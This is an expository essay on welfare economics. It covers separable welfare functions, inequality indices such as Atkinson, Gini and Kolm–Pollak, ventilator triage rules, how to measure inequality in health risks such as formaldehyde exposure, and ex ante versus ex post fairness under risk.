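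A planner can want an index that splits by region without accepting a separable ranking. In *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, Fine (2019) compares the two requirements for indices that do not change when all incomes rise in proportion. Fine finds that deriving the index from a separable, scale-invariant welfare function is more restrictive than requiring it to split by region. For example, the Theil index, a generalised entropy measure that averages (x/μ) × log(x/μ), splits into regional parts but does not come from any sum in the power family.

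Subgroup consistency can also conflict with measuring welfare in familiar units. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, prove that no welfare measure can simultaneously satisfy the transfer principle, have the same units as income, and equal the population-weighted average of its regional values. The EDE meets the first two conditions but not the third. Before the change, at ε = 1, the EDE is 12 in the east and 16 in the west. The average of these is 14, but the national EDE is 13.86.

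Kraay and colleagues use a ratio instead of an amount of income. Their "welfare gap" is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a reference level. If the level is $25 a day, someone on $5 a day has a factor of 5 and someone on $50 has a factor of 0.5, so their gap is 2.75. Lower values are better. Because the gap adds up the reciprocals of incomes, it ranks options as the power family does at ε = 2. The World Bank has adopted it, with a reference level of $25 a day, as its main measure of shared prosperity.

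Separability also affects how planners can find out what the public wants. Researchers often show people one case at a time, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and ask which option they prefer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that this method can miss concerns about equality and proportion, because such concerns apply to a whole set of decisions. Someone who wants two districts to receive kidneys in proportion to their needs can't say which patient should get a particular kidney without knowing where the others went. Flanigan and Si prove that the answers can't reveal the most strongly inseparable concerns, however many questions researchers ask. A planner who fits a separable rule to such answers may conclude that the public cares less about equality than it does.

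### Why the rest of the population might matter

Critics of separability think it discards relevant information. If inequality grows within a poor village while the average stays the same, this may seem to matter more when the next village is equally poor than when it is so rich that the differences among the first villagers look trivial by comparison. In the three-patient example, a patient with 8 years is the best off if the third patient has one year, but has less than half as much as the third patient if that patient has 20. An egalitarian can therefore see 8 years as a privilege in the first case and a disadvantage in the second.

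The difficulty is that, whatever the third patient has, (5, 6) would give the patient with 4 years one more year and the second patient two fewer. If a choice should depend on the strength of the claims for and against it, the third patient should not affect this one, because that patient has no claim either way.

Relative position can change people's lives, as when rich neighbours make it harder for a family to rent a home. Such effects, like the humiliation of the worst-off patient, belong in the measure of well-being, so someone can reject separability for incomes and accept it for well-being. The strongest objection to separability must rest on a case where the others' fortunes do not affect the two people's well-being, and in such cases the intuition that those fortunes matter is much weaker.

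The dispute matters less for small decisions in a large population. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the number of unaffected people grows, many egalitarian rules come to rank options as a prioritarian sum does, provided that the distribution of outcomes among the unaffected stays the same. In a country of millions, a decision about a few people barely changes anyone's rank, so the weights on people's outcomes are nearly the same whichever option the planner chooses.

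In a large population, the mean × (1 − Gini coefficient) weights a small gain by the share of the population that is better off than the person who gains. Suppose we move from (4, 8) to (5, 6), and everyone else's outcomes range evenly from 0 to 9 years. On average, 50 per cent of the population is better off than the first patient as they go from 4 to 5 years, and 22 per cent is better off than the second as they go from 8 to 6. The first patient's gain of one year therefore counts for 50 and the second's loss of two years for 44, so (5, 6) is better. If everyone else's outcomes range evenly from 0 to 10 years instead, the gain counts for 55 and the loss for 60, so (4, 8) is better.

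A national health service could therefore publish a table of weights and let each hospital decide locally, so a sum loses much of its practical advantage. But the service would have to revise the table as the country changed, and hospitals in two countries could treat identical pairs of patients differently.

The scheme that counts each person half as much as the person just below them behaves differently. Wei found that it agrees with leximin once the population is copied enough times, and Tarsney and Thomas show that it also approaches leximin as the number of unaffected people grows. If twenty unaffected people have outcomes between those of two patients, a year for the better-off patient counts less than one two-millionth as much as a year for the worse-off patient.

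### Priority that rises with overall welfare

The state of a whole population sometimes changes how doctors choose between patients. In normal times they often treat the sickest first, but in a disaster they may favour the patients most likely to survive. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, ventilators would go to the patients they were most likely to save. When Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, the staff first evacuated patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

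Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, turn this practice into a welfare function that leans towards the utilitarian sum when overall welfare is low and towards maximin when it is high. Simply switching between the two rules at a threshold can leave the planner with no rule that applies. Suppose one ventilator would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent, or a strong patient's from 50 to 100 per cent. The planner maximises the average chance if welfare is below 0.4, and the lowest chance otherwise. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the strong patient, but welfare (the average) is then 0.55, too high for that rule to apply. Maximising the lowest chance gives it to the frail patient, but welfare (the lowest chance) is then 0.2, too low for that rule.

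Echenique and colleagues solve this problem by requiring the level of welfare that sets the weights to equal the level that the weights produce. In the simplest version of their model, welfare v is the solution to

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × lowest outcome

where outcomes are chances of survival. The right-hand side never rises as v rises, so there is only one solution, called a fixed point:

v = mean / (1 + mean − lowest outcome)

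Treating the strong patient gives a mean of 0.55 and a lowest chance of 0.1, so v is 0.55/1.45, or 0.38. Treating the frail patient gives a v of 0.35/1.15, or 0.30, so the planner treats the strong patient, and no contradiction arises.

The model also covers large populations. Echenique and colleagues show that the planner needs to consider only two policies, treating strong patients first or treating frail patients first. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients are frail and that the chances of survival are the same as before.

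| Ventilators per 100 patients | Expected survivors, strong first | Expected survivors, frail first | Welfare, strong first | Welfare, frail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 59 | 0.427 | 0.424 |
| 60 | 72 | 64 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 70 | 77 | 69 | 0.461 | 0.463 |

The planner treats the strong first when there are fewer than 60 ventilators and the frail first when there are more. In every row, treating the frail first saves eight fewer lives in expectation and raises the lowest chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent. This is worthwhile only if the weight on the lowest chance is above 4/9, and with 60 ventilators welfare is exactly 4/9. In general, as the supply grows, the planner still treats the frail first when they make up a larger share of the patients.

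Here the choice clearly depends on people it does not affect. With 50 ventilators, 30 go to strong patients under either policy, and the planner must decide whether the other 20 go to the 20 frail patients or to 20 more strong ones. With 70 ventilators, 50 go to strong patients under either policy, and the planner faces the same decision about the last 20 but makes it differently because 20 other people now have ventilators. Under a prioritarian sum, those people would make no difference. The sum of logarithms ranks the two policies equally however many ventilators there are, because a ventilator doubles either kind of patient's chance. In the power family, any ε above 1 favours the frail and any ε below 1 favours the strong.

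If there are fewer ventilators than frail patients, the planner always treats the strong first, because some frail patients will go without and the lowest chance will stay at 10 per cent. This part of the result has little to do with welfare-dependent weights. The planner gives no extra weight to treating 19 of the 20 frail patients, which seems hard to justify to those 19 patients.

Triage practice is also weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. Treating the sickest first may lead to few deaths when ventilators are plentiful, because the other patients can wait for the next machine, but those patients may die waiting when ventilators are scarce. Doctors with a fixed objective could therefore change whom they treat first because the consequences of waiting had changed.

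People may instead give more priority to the worst-off as overall welfare falls, and Echenique and colleagues describe a second version of their welfare function that does this. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, for example, Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13 per cent, and the government directed scholarships to the poorest students. Echenique and colleagues also suggest that someone might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $25,000 and $95,000, but prefer incomes of $50,000 and $190,000 to two incomes of $100,000, because nobody in the second comparison is close to poverty.

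A planner can make that pair of choices with an ordinary sum. If each dollar of a person's income up to $45,000 counts three times as much as each dollar above it, the sum is higher for equal incomes in the first case and for unequal incomes in the second. A sum can also become more utilitarian as everyone's outcomes shrink. If x is a person's outcome, the sum of −e^(−x) is higher for (5, 6) than for (4, 8), but higher for (0.4, 0.8) than for (0.5, 0.6). The planner needs a non-separable objective only if the choice of who gets the last 20 ventilators should depend on the ventilators that other patients have.

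## What changes when the thing distributed is a harm?

Most of the outcomes discussed so far have been goods, such as years of healthy life. Regulators who control pollution or dangerous products distribute harms, and analysts have often measured inequality in those harms with formulas that economists designed for incomes. These formulas treat the people at least risk as if they were the poorest.

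### Risks in an income formula

The EDE of a good lies below the mean, but the EDE of a harm should lie above it, because an unequal distribution of harm is as bad as a larger amount shared equally. The EDE formula for incomes therefore gives the wrong result for risks. Suppose one person has a risk of death of 1 in a million and another has a risk of 9 in a million. At ε = 1, the formula gives the geometric mean, 3 in a million, which implies that two equal risks of 4 in a million would be worse than the original risks. Yet the equal risks add up to 8 in a million instead of 10, and the person in more danger is much safer.

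The formula goes wrong for harms because it gives the most weight to people with low numbers, who are now the safest. At ε = 1, the weight on a small change is proportional to 1/x, so it is nine times as large for the person at 1 as for the person at 9. A planner who minimised the geometric mean would cut the safer person's risk from 1 to 0.5 rather than the other person's from 9 to 5, because the first cut lowers the mean to 2.12 and the second lowers it only to 2.24.

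Minimising the Atkinson index avoids part of this problem, because the index still satisfies the transfer principle. But it favours the wrong people when Lorenz curves cross. In the earlier choice between (3, 9, 9) and (4, 5, 12) years of life, the second option was better for the worst-off patient and had the lower index once ε was above about 1.16. If the same numbers are risks, the index is still lower for (4, 5, 12), but the worst-off person is now the one with the highest number. A planner who raises ε above 1.16 to protect the worst-off will therefore choose the option in which that person's risk is 12 rather than 9.

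People who face no risk cause a further difficulty, because a single risk of zero raises the index to its maximum of 1 whenever ε is 1 or more.

### Deaths or survivals

A 0.1 risk of death is also a 0.9 chance of survival. The choice of description shouldn't affect which policy is best, but it can reverse how policies rank by the Gini coefficient.

| Option | Risks of death | Gini of death risks | Chances of survival | Gini of survival chances |
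|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Second | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.083 |

The first option is safer for both people. A planner who minimises the Gini coefficient of survival chances chooses it, but one who minimises the Gini coefficient of death risks chooses the second, which more than doubles each person's risk. The gap between the two people is 0.1 in the first option and 0.2 in the second, whether we measure survival or death. But the coefficient divides by the mean, which does depend on which we measure. The mean risk of death is small in the first option, so even a small gap gives a large coefficient.

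If two options have the same mean, the Gini coefficient ranks them in the same order whether it is applied to risks of death or to chances of survival. The Atkinson index can reverse the order. At ε = 2, it is higher for death risks of (3, 9, 9) per cent than for (4, 5, 12) per cent, but lower for the matching survival chances of (97, 91, 91) per cent than for (96, 95, 88) per cent.

### The proposal and Cox's objections

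Estimates of the health benefits of pollution control usually give a total and little detail about who benefits. Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann (2006), in *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, proposed adding a measure of inequality. They found 19 candidates in the literature and compared the main ones against a list of requirements. These included satisfying the transfer principle, allowing analysts to split inequality by population group, and letting decision-makers vary the weight on different parts of the distribution. They concluded that the Atkinson index met the requirements best. They also suggested plotting each policy's health benefits against its effect on the index, and discarding any policy that did worse than another on both.

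The weighting problem affects the example Levy and colleagues use to illustrate the method. Ten areas of 100 people each have pollution levels from 1 to 10. Some people are twice as susceptible as others, and more of them live in the more polluted areas. The regulator can halve pollution in any set of areas whose levels add up to 10. Halving it in area 10 alone does the most for both health and equality. If the regulator cannot do that, Levy and colleagues find that a high ε brings a trade-off between the two aims.

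This trade-off comes largely from the formula. Cleaning up areas 1 and 9 removes 860 units of risk, while cleaning up areas 4 and 6 removes 710. At ε = 10, the first policy raises the Atkinson index from 0.85 to 0.92 and the second lowers it to 0.84. The index rises under the first policy because the people in area 1, who were already the safest, become even safer. The large improvement in area 9, where people face much higher risks, hardly affects the index.

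In 2011, Neal Fann and colleagues applied the Atkinson index to air pollution in Detroit. Their paper, *Maximizing health benefits and minimizing inequality*, compared a traditional control strategy with one designed around local health risks. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox responded to this line of work in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012), where he wrote that applying the index to risks of death was "neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable". He wanted comparisons of risk to start from axioms made for probabilities, and to account for the many risks people face and how those risks change over time.

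Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, discuss two of Cox's more specific complaints. One is that the ranking can depend on whether the analyst counts deaths or survivals. The other is that the index treats risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as exactly as unequal as risks of 1 and 0.2. The ratio is five to one in both pairs, but in the second pair one person is certain to die and the other will probably live.

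*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* (Harper, Ruder and colleagues, including Levy, 2013) accepts that when the outcome is a harm, a higher ε puts more weight on the wrong end of the distribution, the people who face the least harm. It suggests describing health as a good where possible, using the reciprocal of each risk, or avoiding extreme values of ε.

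Taking reciprocals is a poor remedy. *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2013) shows that the resulting welfare function ranks a more equal division of the same total risk as worse whenever ε is below 2. For instance, the reciprocals of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 1/3, while equal risks of 4 give 1/4. A planner who maximises this mean therefore prefers the unequal risks, despite their higher total. According to Levy and colleagues, applied studies typically use values of ε between 0.25 and 2, so the remedy fails across almost the whole usual range.

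### Changing the sign of the parameter

Sheriff and Maguire instead change the sign of the parameter in the exponent. If ε still stands for the strength of inequality aversion, the formulas for a harm are

EDE = (average of xᵢ^(1+ε))^(1/(1+ε))

index = EDE / mean − 1

For risks of 1 and 9 at ε = 1, the EDE is the square root of 41, or 6.40, above the mean of 5. The index is 0.28, so the planner would accept a 28 per cent higher average risk if everyone faced the same risk. The weight on a small reduction in a person's risk x is now proportional to x^ε, so at ε = 1 it is nine times as large for the person at 9 as for the person at 1. People with no risk no longer cause difficulty.

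The new formula also corrects the earlier choices. The EDE is lower for (3, 9, 9) than for (4, 5, 12) at every positive ε, so the planner protects the person who would otherwise face a risk of 12. In the ten-area example at ε = 1, the index is 0.240 after cleaning up areas 1 and 9 and 0.289 after cleaning up areas 4 and 6, so the policy with the larger health benefit is now also the more equal one.

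Sheriff and Maguire's second change is to rank policies by the EDE and use the index only to describe them. Levy and colleagues had reported total benefits and inequality separately, partly to keep analysts from imposing their own view of how to trade one against the other. Sheriff and Maguire reply that choosing an index already involves such a view, since each index belongs to a particular way of ranking distributions with different means. They argue that anyone who rejects that ranking should not use the index. Their conclusion resembles Kaplow's argument that welfare rather than inequality should decide between options.

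These changes do not resolve either of Cox's specific complaints. The new index still doesn't reflect the overall size of the risks. At ε = 1, it is 0.202 both for risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 and for risks of 1 and 0.2. The ranking of options can also still depend on whether they are described by death risks or survival chances. Suppose a planner must choose between death risks of (0.1, 0.5) and (0.34, 0.34). At ε = 1, the EDE of the death risks is 0.361 for the first option and 0.34 for the second, so the second is better. But if the planner applies the ordinary formula for goods to the survival chances, the EDE is 0.671 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the first is better.

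### Relative and absolute inequality

Cox's example of the two pairs depends on whether inequality is measured by ratios or by differences. A relative index, such as the Gini coefficient or the Atkinson index, stays the same when everyone's outcome changes by the same percentage. An absolute index, such as the variance, stays the same when everyone's outcome changes by the same amount.

Absolute and relative inequality indices can give opposite results on whether a policy has reduced inequality. If a filter cuts one person's risk from 2 to 0.8 in a million and another's from 10 to 5, the difference between their risks falls from 8 to 4.2 in a million, but the ratio rises from 5 to 6.25.

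Relative indices have practical advantages. As Harper and colleagues point out, studies of disease usually report how many times more likely an exposed person is to fall ill. An error in that estimate may multiply everyone's calculated risk by the same factor, which leaves a relative index unchanged. A relative index also gives the same answer whether the analyst measures pollution in parts per million or parts per billion. The same property lets economists compare income inequality between countries that use different currencies.

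On the other hand, reducing a risk of death changes more than the units it is measured in, unlike converting money to another currency. Harper and colleagues describe four people whose health scores fall from (10, 10, 8, 8) to (5, 5, 4, 4). Relative inequality is unchanged, but someone could say that inequality has halved, because making the four equal now requires moving one unit of health instead of two. Levy and colleagues cite surveys in which many people took positions between the relative and absolute views, and the answer depended on how large the outcomes were to begin with.

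Absolute measures have a further advantage in studies of a single pollutant, because people also face background risks that analysts leave out. Suppose everyone faces a background risk of 100 in a million, plus 1 or 9 in a million from the pollutant. With the power formula at ε = 1, inequality adds 1.40 to the mean if the analyst counts only the pollutant, but 0.08 if the analyst counts the total risk. The penalty for the pollutant's unequal effects therefore depends on how much other risk the analyst includes. An absolute measure gives the same penalty in both cases if the background risk is the same for everyone.

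### The Kolm–Pollak measure

The absolute counterpart of the power family is the Kolm–Pollak measure, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and the economist Robert Pollak. It follows from requiring the planner to use a sum and to keep the same ranking when everyone's harm rises by the same amount. Suppose a small reduction counts r times as much for someone at 3 as for someone at 2. Adding one unit to everyone's harm must not change this ratio, so a reduction also counts r times as much at 4 as at 3, and so on. The weight therefore grows by the same factor with each extra unit of harm. If we write this factor as e^κ, the weight at level x is proportional to e^(κx), and the formulas for a harm are

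EDE = (1/κ) × log(average of e^(κxᵢ))

index = EDE − mean

where log is the natural logarithm and κ is a positive number. (Sheriff and Maguire write the same formulas with a negative κ.) As κ approaches zero, the EDE approaches the mean, and as κ grows, it approaches the highest harm that anyone suffers. For a good, y, the same reasoning gives

EDE = −(1/κ) × log(average of e^(−κyᵢ))

This measure ranks options in the same order whether the planner counts deaths or survivals. If x is a person's risk of death, the chance of survival is y = 1 − x, so e^(−κy) = e^(−κ) × e^(κx). The average of e^(−κy) is therefore e^(−κ) times the average of e^(κx). Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

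EDE of survival = 1 − EDE of death

Whichever option has the lower EDE of death must then have the higher EDE of survival. At κ = 5, the first option in the earlier table has an EDE of 0.156 for death and 0.844 for survival, and the second has 0.424 for death and 0.576 for survival. The index is 0.006 for the first option and 0.024 for the second, whether it is calculated from death or survival. The index also differs between Cox's two pairs of risks. It is 0.265 for risks of 1 and 0.2, and less than one in a million for risks of 0.001 and 0.0002.

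Sheriff and Maguire also prove that the power family cannot match deaths to survivals in this way. Their proof lets the upper limit on harm, M, vary. If everyone's harm and the limit both rise by d, the matching goods, M − x, stay the same, and so does their EDE. The EDE of the harm equals M minus the EDE of the goods, so it must rise by exactly d. The power formula does not meet this requirement. At ε = 1, raising risks of 1 and 9 to 2 and 10 raises the EDE from 6.40 to 7.21, an increase of 0.81 instead of 1.

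This proof is more persuasive for some harms than for others. Years of life lost have no natural upper limit, since an analyst could count them from age 80 or age 90, and it would be awkward if that choice affected the ranking. But a probability always has an upper limit of 1. A planner who likes the power formula for death risks can define the EDE of survival as one minus the EDE of death, and the two will always give the same ranking. The planner then has to explain why ratios matter for death risks and not for survival chances, but the distinction may be defensible when the risks are tiny and everyone's chance of survival is close to 1.

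A planner who does not need the objective to be a sum can also avoid the reversal by using the Gini coefficient. For a good, the objective is the mean × (1 − Gini coefficient). For a harm, it is the mean × (1 + Gini coefficient), which equals the mean plus half the average gap between pairs. Gaps are the same for deaths and survivals, so the two versions give matching EDEs. For example, death risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.175, and the corresponding survival chances give 0.825. The objective also has no parameter that depends on units. Its drawback is that it is not separable.

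### Why the parameter depends on the unit

The exponent κx must be a pure number, so κ is measured per unit of harm. If x is in kilograms, κ is per kilogram. Converting x to pounds multiplies it by 2.2, so the analyst must divide κ by 2.2. The parameter of the power family needs no such adjustment.

Failing to adjust κ when the units change can reverse a ranking. Suppose one option has risks of 1 and 9 cases per million, and another has equal risks of 6.5. If κ is 0.3, the first option has an EDE of 6.98, so the second is better. In cases per 100,000, the risks are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first option and 0.65 each for the second. If κ stays at 0.3, the first option has an EDE of 0.52 and appears better. Raising κ to 3 restores the original ranking.

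The unit also makes it hard to say what a reasonable κ would be. In the power family, a 1 per cent rise in someone's harm raises the weight on that person by about ε per cent. In the Kolm–Pollak measure, it raises the weight by about κx per cent, which is more for people who suffer more harm. Sheriff and Maguire start with a value of ε like those used for incomes and choose the κ that brings κxᵢ as close to it as possible across the population, by minimising the sum of squared differences. The result is

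κ = ε × (sum of xᵢ) / (sum of xᵢ²)

This method partly brings back the feature that Cox disliked. Multiplying every risk by 1,000 divides κ by 1,000, so if separate studies of Cox's two pairs each set κ this way, inequality would add the same percentage to the mean in both. Sheriff and Maguire (2013) advise setting κ once for all the policies that affect a given outcome, so that those policies can be compared. Comparing the inequality of two different cancer risks would require one κ for both.

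### Formaldehyde in American homes

Sheriff and Maguire applied the Kolm–Pollak measure to a US rule about formaldehyde, a chemical linked to cancer that can escape from the resins in plywood, particleboard and similar products. High levels in the trailers that housed people after Hurricane Katrina helped prompt Congress to pass a law on emissions in 2010. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then simulated formaldehyde levels in nine types of home, converted them into risks of fatal cancer, and used survey data to estimate who lived in such homes. The data cover 296 million people and three scenarios: no new rule, the EPA's proposed rule, and a stricter standard requiring resins with no added formaldehyde.

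| Fatal cancers per million people | No new rule | EPA proposal | No added formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 1.217 | 1.183 | 1.081 |
| Highest individual risk | 16.3 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| EDE | 1.352 | 1.294 | 1.141 |
| Kolm–Pollak index | 0.135 | 0.112 | 0.060 |

Without a new rule, the unequal distribution of risk is as bad as an equal risk for everyone about 11 per cent above the mean. That equal risk is called the equally distributed equivalent (EDE). The strict standard lowers the mean by 11 per cent and the EDE by 16 per cent. The EDE falls more because the standard also reduces inequality. The three scenarios stay in the same order when inequality aversion is half as strong or one and a half times as strong.

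The study also found that the EPA's proposal lowered the EDE more for people below the poverty line (by 0.073) than for people above it (by 0.055), despite concern that the rule would mostly help richer people because formaldehyde levels are highest in new homes and around new furniture. The EDE fell by 0.074 for Hispanic people, who had the highest EDE of any racial or ethnic group, and by 0.051 for White people, who had the lowest. These unequal improvements narrow existing gaps, which is why *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* (Maguire and Sheriff, 2011) recommends comparing the distributions of risk before and after a policy instead of only the distribution of its benefits.

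Ranking groups by the inequality index can be misleading. Under the strict standard, White people have the highest index of any racial or ethnic group, at 0.062, compared with 0.048 for Black people. But White people also have the lowest mean risk and the lowest EDE, so their distribution is the best one to belong to.

The study illustrates the method clearly but tests it weakly. Each stricter standard lowers the mean, the spread and the highest risk in every group, so a planner who looked only at average risk would rank the three scenarios in the same order. The EDE also leaves out costs. Based on the mean risks, the proposal would prevent about 10 of 360 fatal cancers and the strict standard about 40, and a regulator still has to decide whether preventing the extra 30 is worth the added expense.

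The lowest risk in every group is zero, so for ε of 1 or more the ordinary Atkinson index would have been 1 for every group in every scenario, which would have made it useless for comparing them.

In a large population, however, a single extreme risk can dominate the Kolm–Pollak measure. The means and standard deviations in the study imply a κ of about 0.3 for risks measured in cases per million. A small reduction then counts about 90 times as much for the person at the highest risk as for someone at average risk, which some planners might accept. But if just one of the 296 million people had a risk of 165 in a million, the EDE would rise to about 100. The planner would then consider the distribution as bad as giving everyone a risk of 100 in a million, which would mean nearly 30,000 fatal cancers. Under the power formula with ε = 0.5, that one person would make almost no difference. Anyone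 who uses the Kolm–Pollak measure should check how far the result depends on a few extreme risks, particularly when those risks come from a model.

### Cox's broader objections

Sheriff and Maguire answer Cox's complaints about the formula, provided analysts use the same κ for all the risks they compare. Cox's objection that risks are multidimensional still applies to their study. Suppose each of two pollutants gives one of two neighbours a risk of 1 and the other a risk of 9. If the same neighbour gets the higher risk both times, the combined risks are roughly 2 and 18. If each neighbour gets the higher risk once, the combined risks are roughly 10 and 10. The EDE for each pollutant is the same in both cases, so an analyst who studies each pollutant separately cannot distinguish the two cases.

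The same sums apply to a single pollutant over two years, which is Cox's point about time. Formaldehyde emissions fall as a home ages, so a family that faces a high risk this year may face a low one later. Two families who take turns living in new homes could have equal lifetime risks even though their risks were unequal every year.

Adding up each person's risks of death over all pollutants and years would solve both problems in principle, but few regulators have the data, and the total would not cover other kinds of disadvantage. Sheriff and Maguire acknowledge that their EDE compares the pollution that rich and poor people face as if their lives were otherwise the same. They mention an alternative from Marc Fleurbaey, which replaces each person's income and health with a single figure, the lowest income the person would accept in place of their actual income if they also got perfect health.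 This figure is a good, so the ordinary income formulas would apply to it, but Sheriff and Maguire consider the data requirements daunting.

Cox also asked for axioms designed for probabilities, some of which already existed. *De Minimis and Equity in Risk* (Mosler, 1997) derives a class of indices from eight axioms, with one parameter for inequality aversion and another for the level below which a risk is negligible. These indices give priority to reducing high risks.

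It is harder to explain why unequal risks of death are worse than equal ones with the same average. Sheriff and Maguire justify the preference for equality by imagining someone who will be given a random place in the population and dislikes uncertainty. This makes sense for doses of a pollutant, since doubling the dose may more than double the damage. But an even chance of facing a risk of 1 in a million or 9 in a million amounts to a risk of 5 in a million. Someone who cares only about whether they will die has no reason to prefer a certain risk of 5 in a million, and would be mistaken to accept equal risks of 6.5 in a million instead of the unequal ones, as the planner with a κ of 0.3 does. A planner who penalises unequal risks therefore needs a different reason, such as the belief that exposing one person to nine times the danger of another is unfair.

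## Should a risk be judged by people's chances or by what happens to them?

Economists call a judgement about a risk ex ante if it concerns people's chances before the risk resolves, and ex post if it concerns what happens to them. Someone who thinks it unfair to expose one person to far more danger than another is judging ex ante. A planner who looks only at who ends up alive or dead is judging ex post. The utilitarian sum gives the same ranking either way, because the expected total of well-being equals the sum of everyone's expected well-being. For prioritarian sums and inequality measures, the two approaches can give different rankings.

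### One expected death, three ways

Suppose that Omar and Lena are both 25, and each will live to 81 unless a hazard kills them now. Their lifespans in years stand for their lifetime well-being. Each of three hazards causes one death on average:

- Named death: Omar dies and Lena lives.
- Split gamble: a coin decides which of them dies.
- Joint gamble: a coin decides whether both die or neither does.

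The planner's concave function, g, is the square root, so a life of 25 years scores 5 and a life of 81 years scores 9. The ex post prioritarian rule adds up g(lifespan) across people for each outcome of the coin toss, then averages the sums. The ex ante prioritarian rule averages each person's lifespan over the toss, then adds up g(expected lifespan). The EDE of an outcome is the lifespan that, if both people had it, would be as good as that outcome, and the expected EDE is its average over the toss.

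| Rule | Named death | Split gamble | Joint gamble | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilitarian sum | 106 | 106 | 106 | Tie |
| Ex post prioritarian sum | 14 | 14 | 14 | Tie |
| Ex ante prioritarian sum | 14 | 14.56 | 14.56 | Split or joint |
| Gap between expected lifespans (lower is better) | 56 | 0 | 0 | Split or joint |
| Expected gap between lifespans (lower is better) | 56 | 56 | 0 | Joint |
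| Expected EDE | 49 | 49 | 53 | Joint |
| Expected square of the number of deaths (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Named or split |

As in the earlier coin toss between 4 and 8 years, the ex post prioritarian sum ranks the split and joint gambles equally, while the expected EDE ranks the joint gamble higher. The last row represents a planner who thinks two deaths at once are more than twice as bad as one.

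### Diamond's objection

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum gives no value to fair chances. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government can give an indivisible good to one of two identical people outright, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Harsanyi assumed that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is no better than either. A government that doesn't mind who gets the good must therefore see no advantage in tossing the coin. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

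Some courts have agreed. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots. The judge argued that a lottery is fair and also guards against partiality.

A standard reply is that a planner who values coin tosses will never stop tossing. Once the coin has chosen Lena, Omar has no chance left, so it seems fair to toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that Omar has already had his chance. In one of their examples, two people compete for a unit of health worth 10 to either of them. The planner also has two units of money to share, worth 2 to a person who gets one and 3 to a person who gets both. The planner maximises the product of expected utilities, so the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7,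 and the product is 49.

After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. A planner who starts afresh will give all the money to the loser, because that raises the product to 10 × 3 = 30. But if the planner keeps counting what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, breaking the plan changes the expected utilities to 6 for the winner and 7.5 for the loser. Their product is 45, less than the 49 under the plan, so the planner keeps to the plan.

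This makes ex ante fairness consistent over time, but the planner has to remember chances that people had and lost. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their genes. Epstein and Segal reply that the biological lottery may already have served as the coin toss, and then another toss could make matters worse. But they don't say when the planner's records should begin. A hospital that followed their approach would have to decide whether a patient with an inherited disease has already had a fair chance of health.

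John Broome has suggested counting a fair chance as part of a person's outcome. If having had a chance is worth one year to whoever dies, the split gamble gives lifespans equivalent to 26 and 81, and even a utilitarian will prefer it to the named death. This seems a better answer to Diamond, because the planner can respect fair chances without changing the rule for adding up outcomes. However, the planner must estimate how much having had a chance is worth to the person who dies.

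### A conflict between two principles

Suppose that a drug would protect Omar and Lena from the hazard but shorten both their lives to 50 years.

| Rule | Drug (50 years each) | Split gamble | Joint gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilitarian sum | 100 | 106 | 106 |
| Ex ante prioritarian sum | 14.14 | 14.56 | 14.56 |
| Ex post prioritarian sum | 14.14 | 14 | 14 |
| Expected EDE | 50 | 49 | 53 |

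The split gamble gives each person an expected 53 years, a better prospect than the drug offers. A planner who follows the Pareto principle for chances must therefore prefer the gamble, which the ex ante rule also ranks higher. Yet however the coin lands, one person will have 25 years and the other 81. The planner's own function scores that outcome at 14, below the 14.14 it gives the drug's outcome of two 50-year lives. The planner has therefore chosen an option that is certain to turn out worse by that function, which violates a principle called dominance.

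Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a larger example in which climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. The resulting distribution is much worse in both cases, but an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless if nobody's expected well-being falls.

No rule that satisfies the transfer principle can avoid this conflict in every case. Each person has the same expected lifespan under the split gamble as under a certain 53 years for each, so the two options are equally good by the Pareto principle for chances. But by the transfer principle, (53, 53) is better than either (25, 81) or (81, 25), so the certain option is better by dominance. Adler notes that utilitarians avoid the conflict because they do not accept the transfer principle in its strict form.

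Adler and Fleurbaey would both give up the Pareto principle for chances, for similar reasons. The planner already knows that the split gamble will leave one person dead at 25. That person would prefer the drug if they knew how the coin would land. The two people agree on the gamble only because neither knows who will lose, so a planner who follows their agreement is relying on preferences that depend on that ignorance.

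This argument doesn't apply to the joint gamble, because Omar and Lena will share the same fate and their interests won't conflict even once the outcome is known. The ex post prioritarian rule still favours the drug, although both people would rather gamble. Fleurbaey objects that the rule makes the planner more cautious than the people at risk, even though the gamble can't create any inequality that would justify the extra caution.

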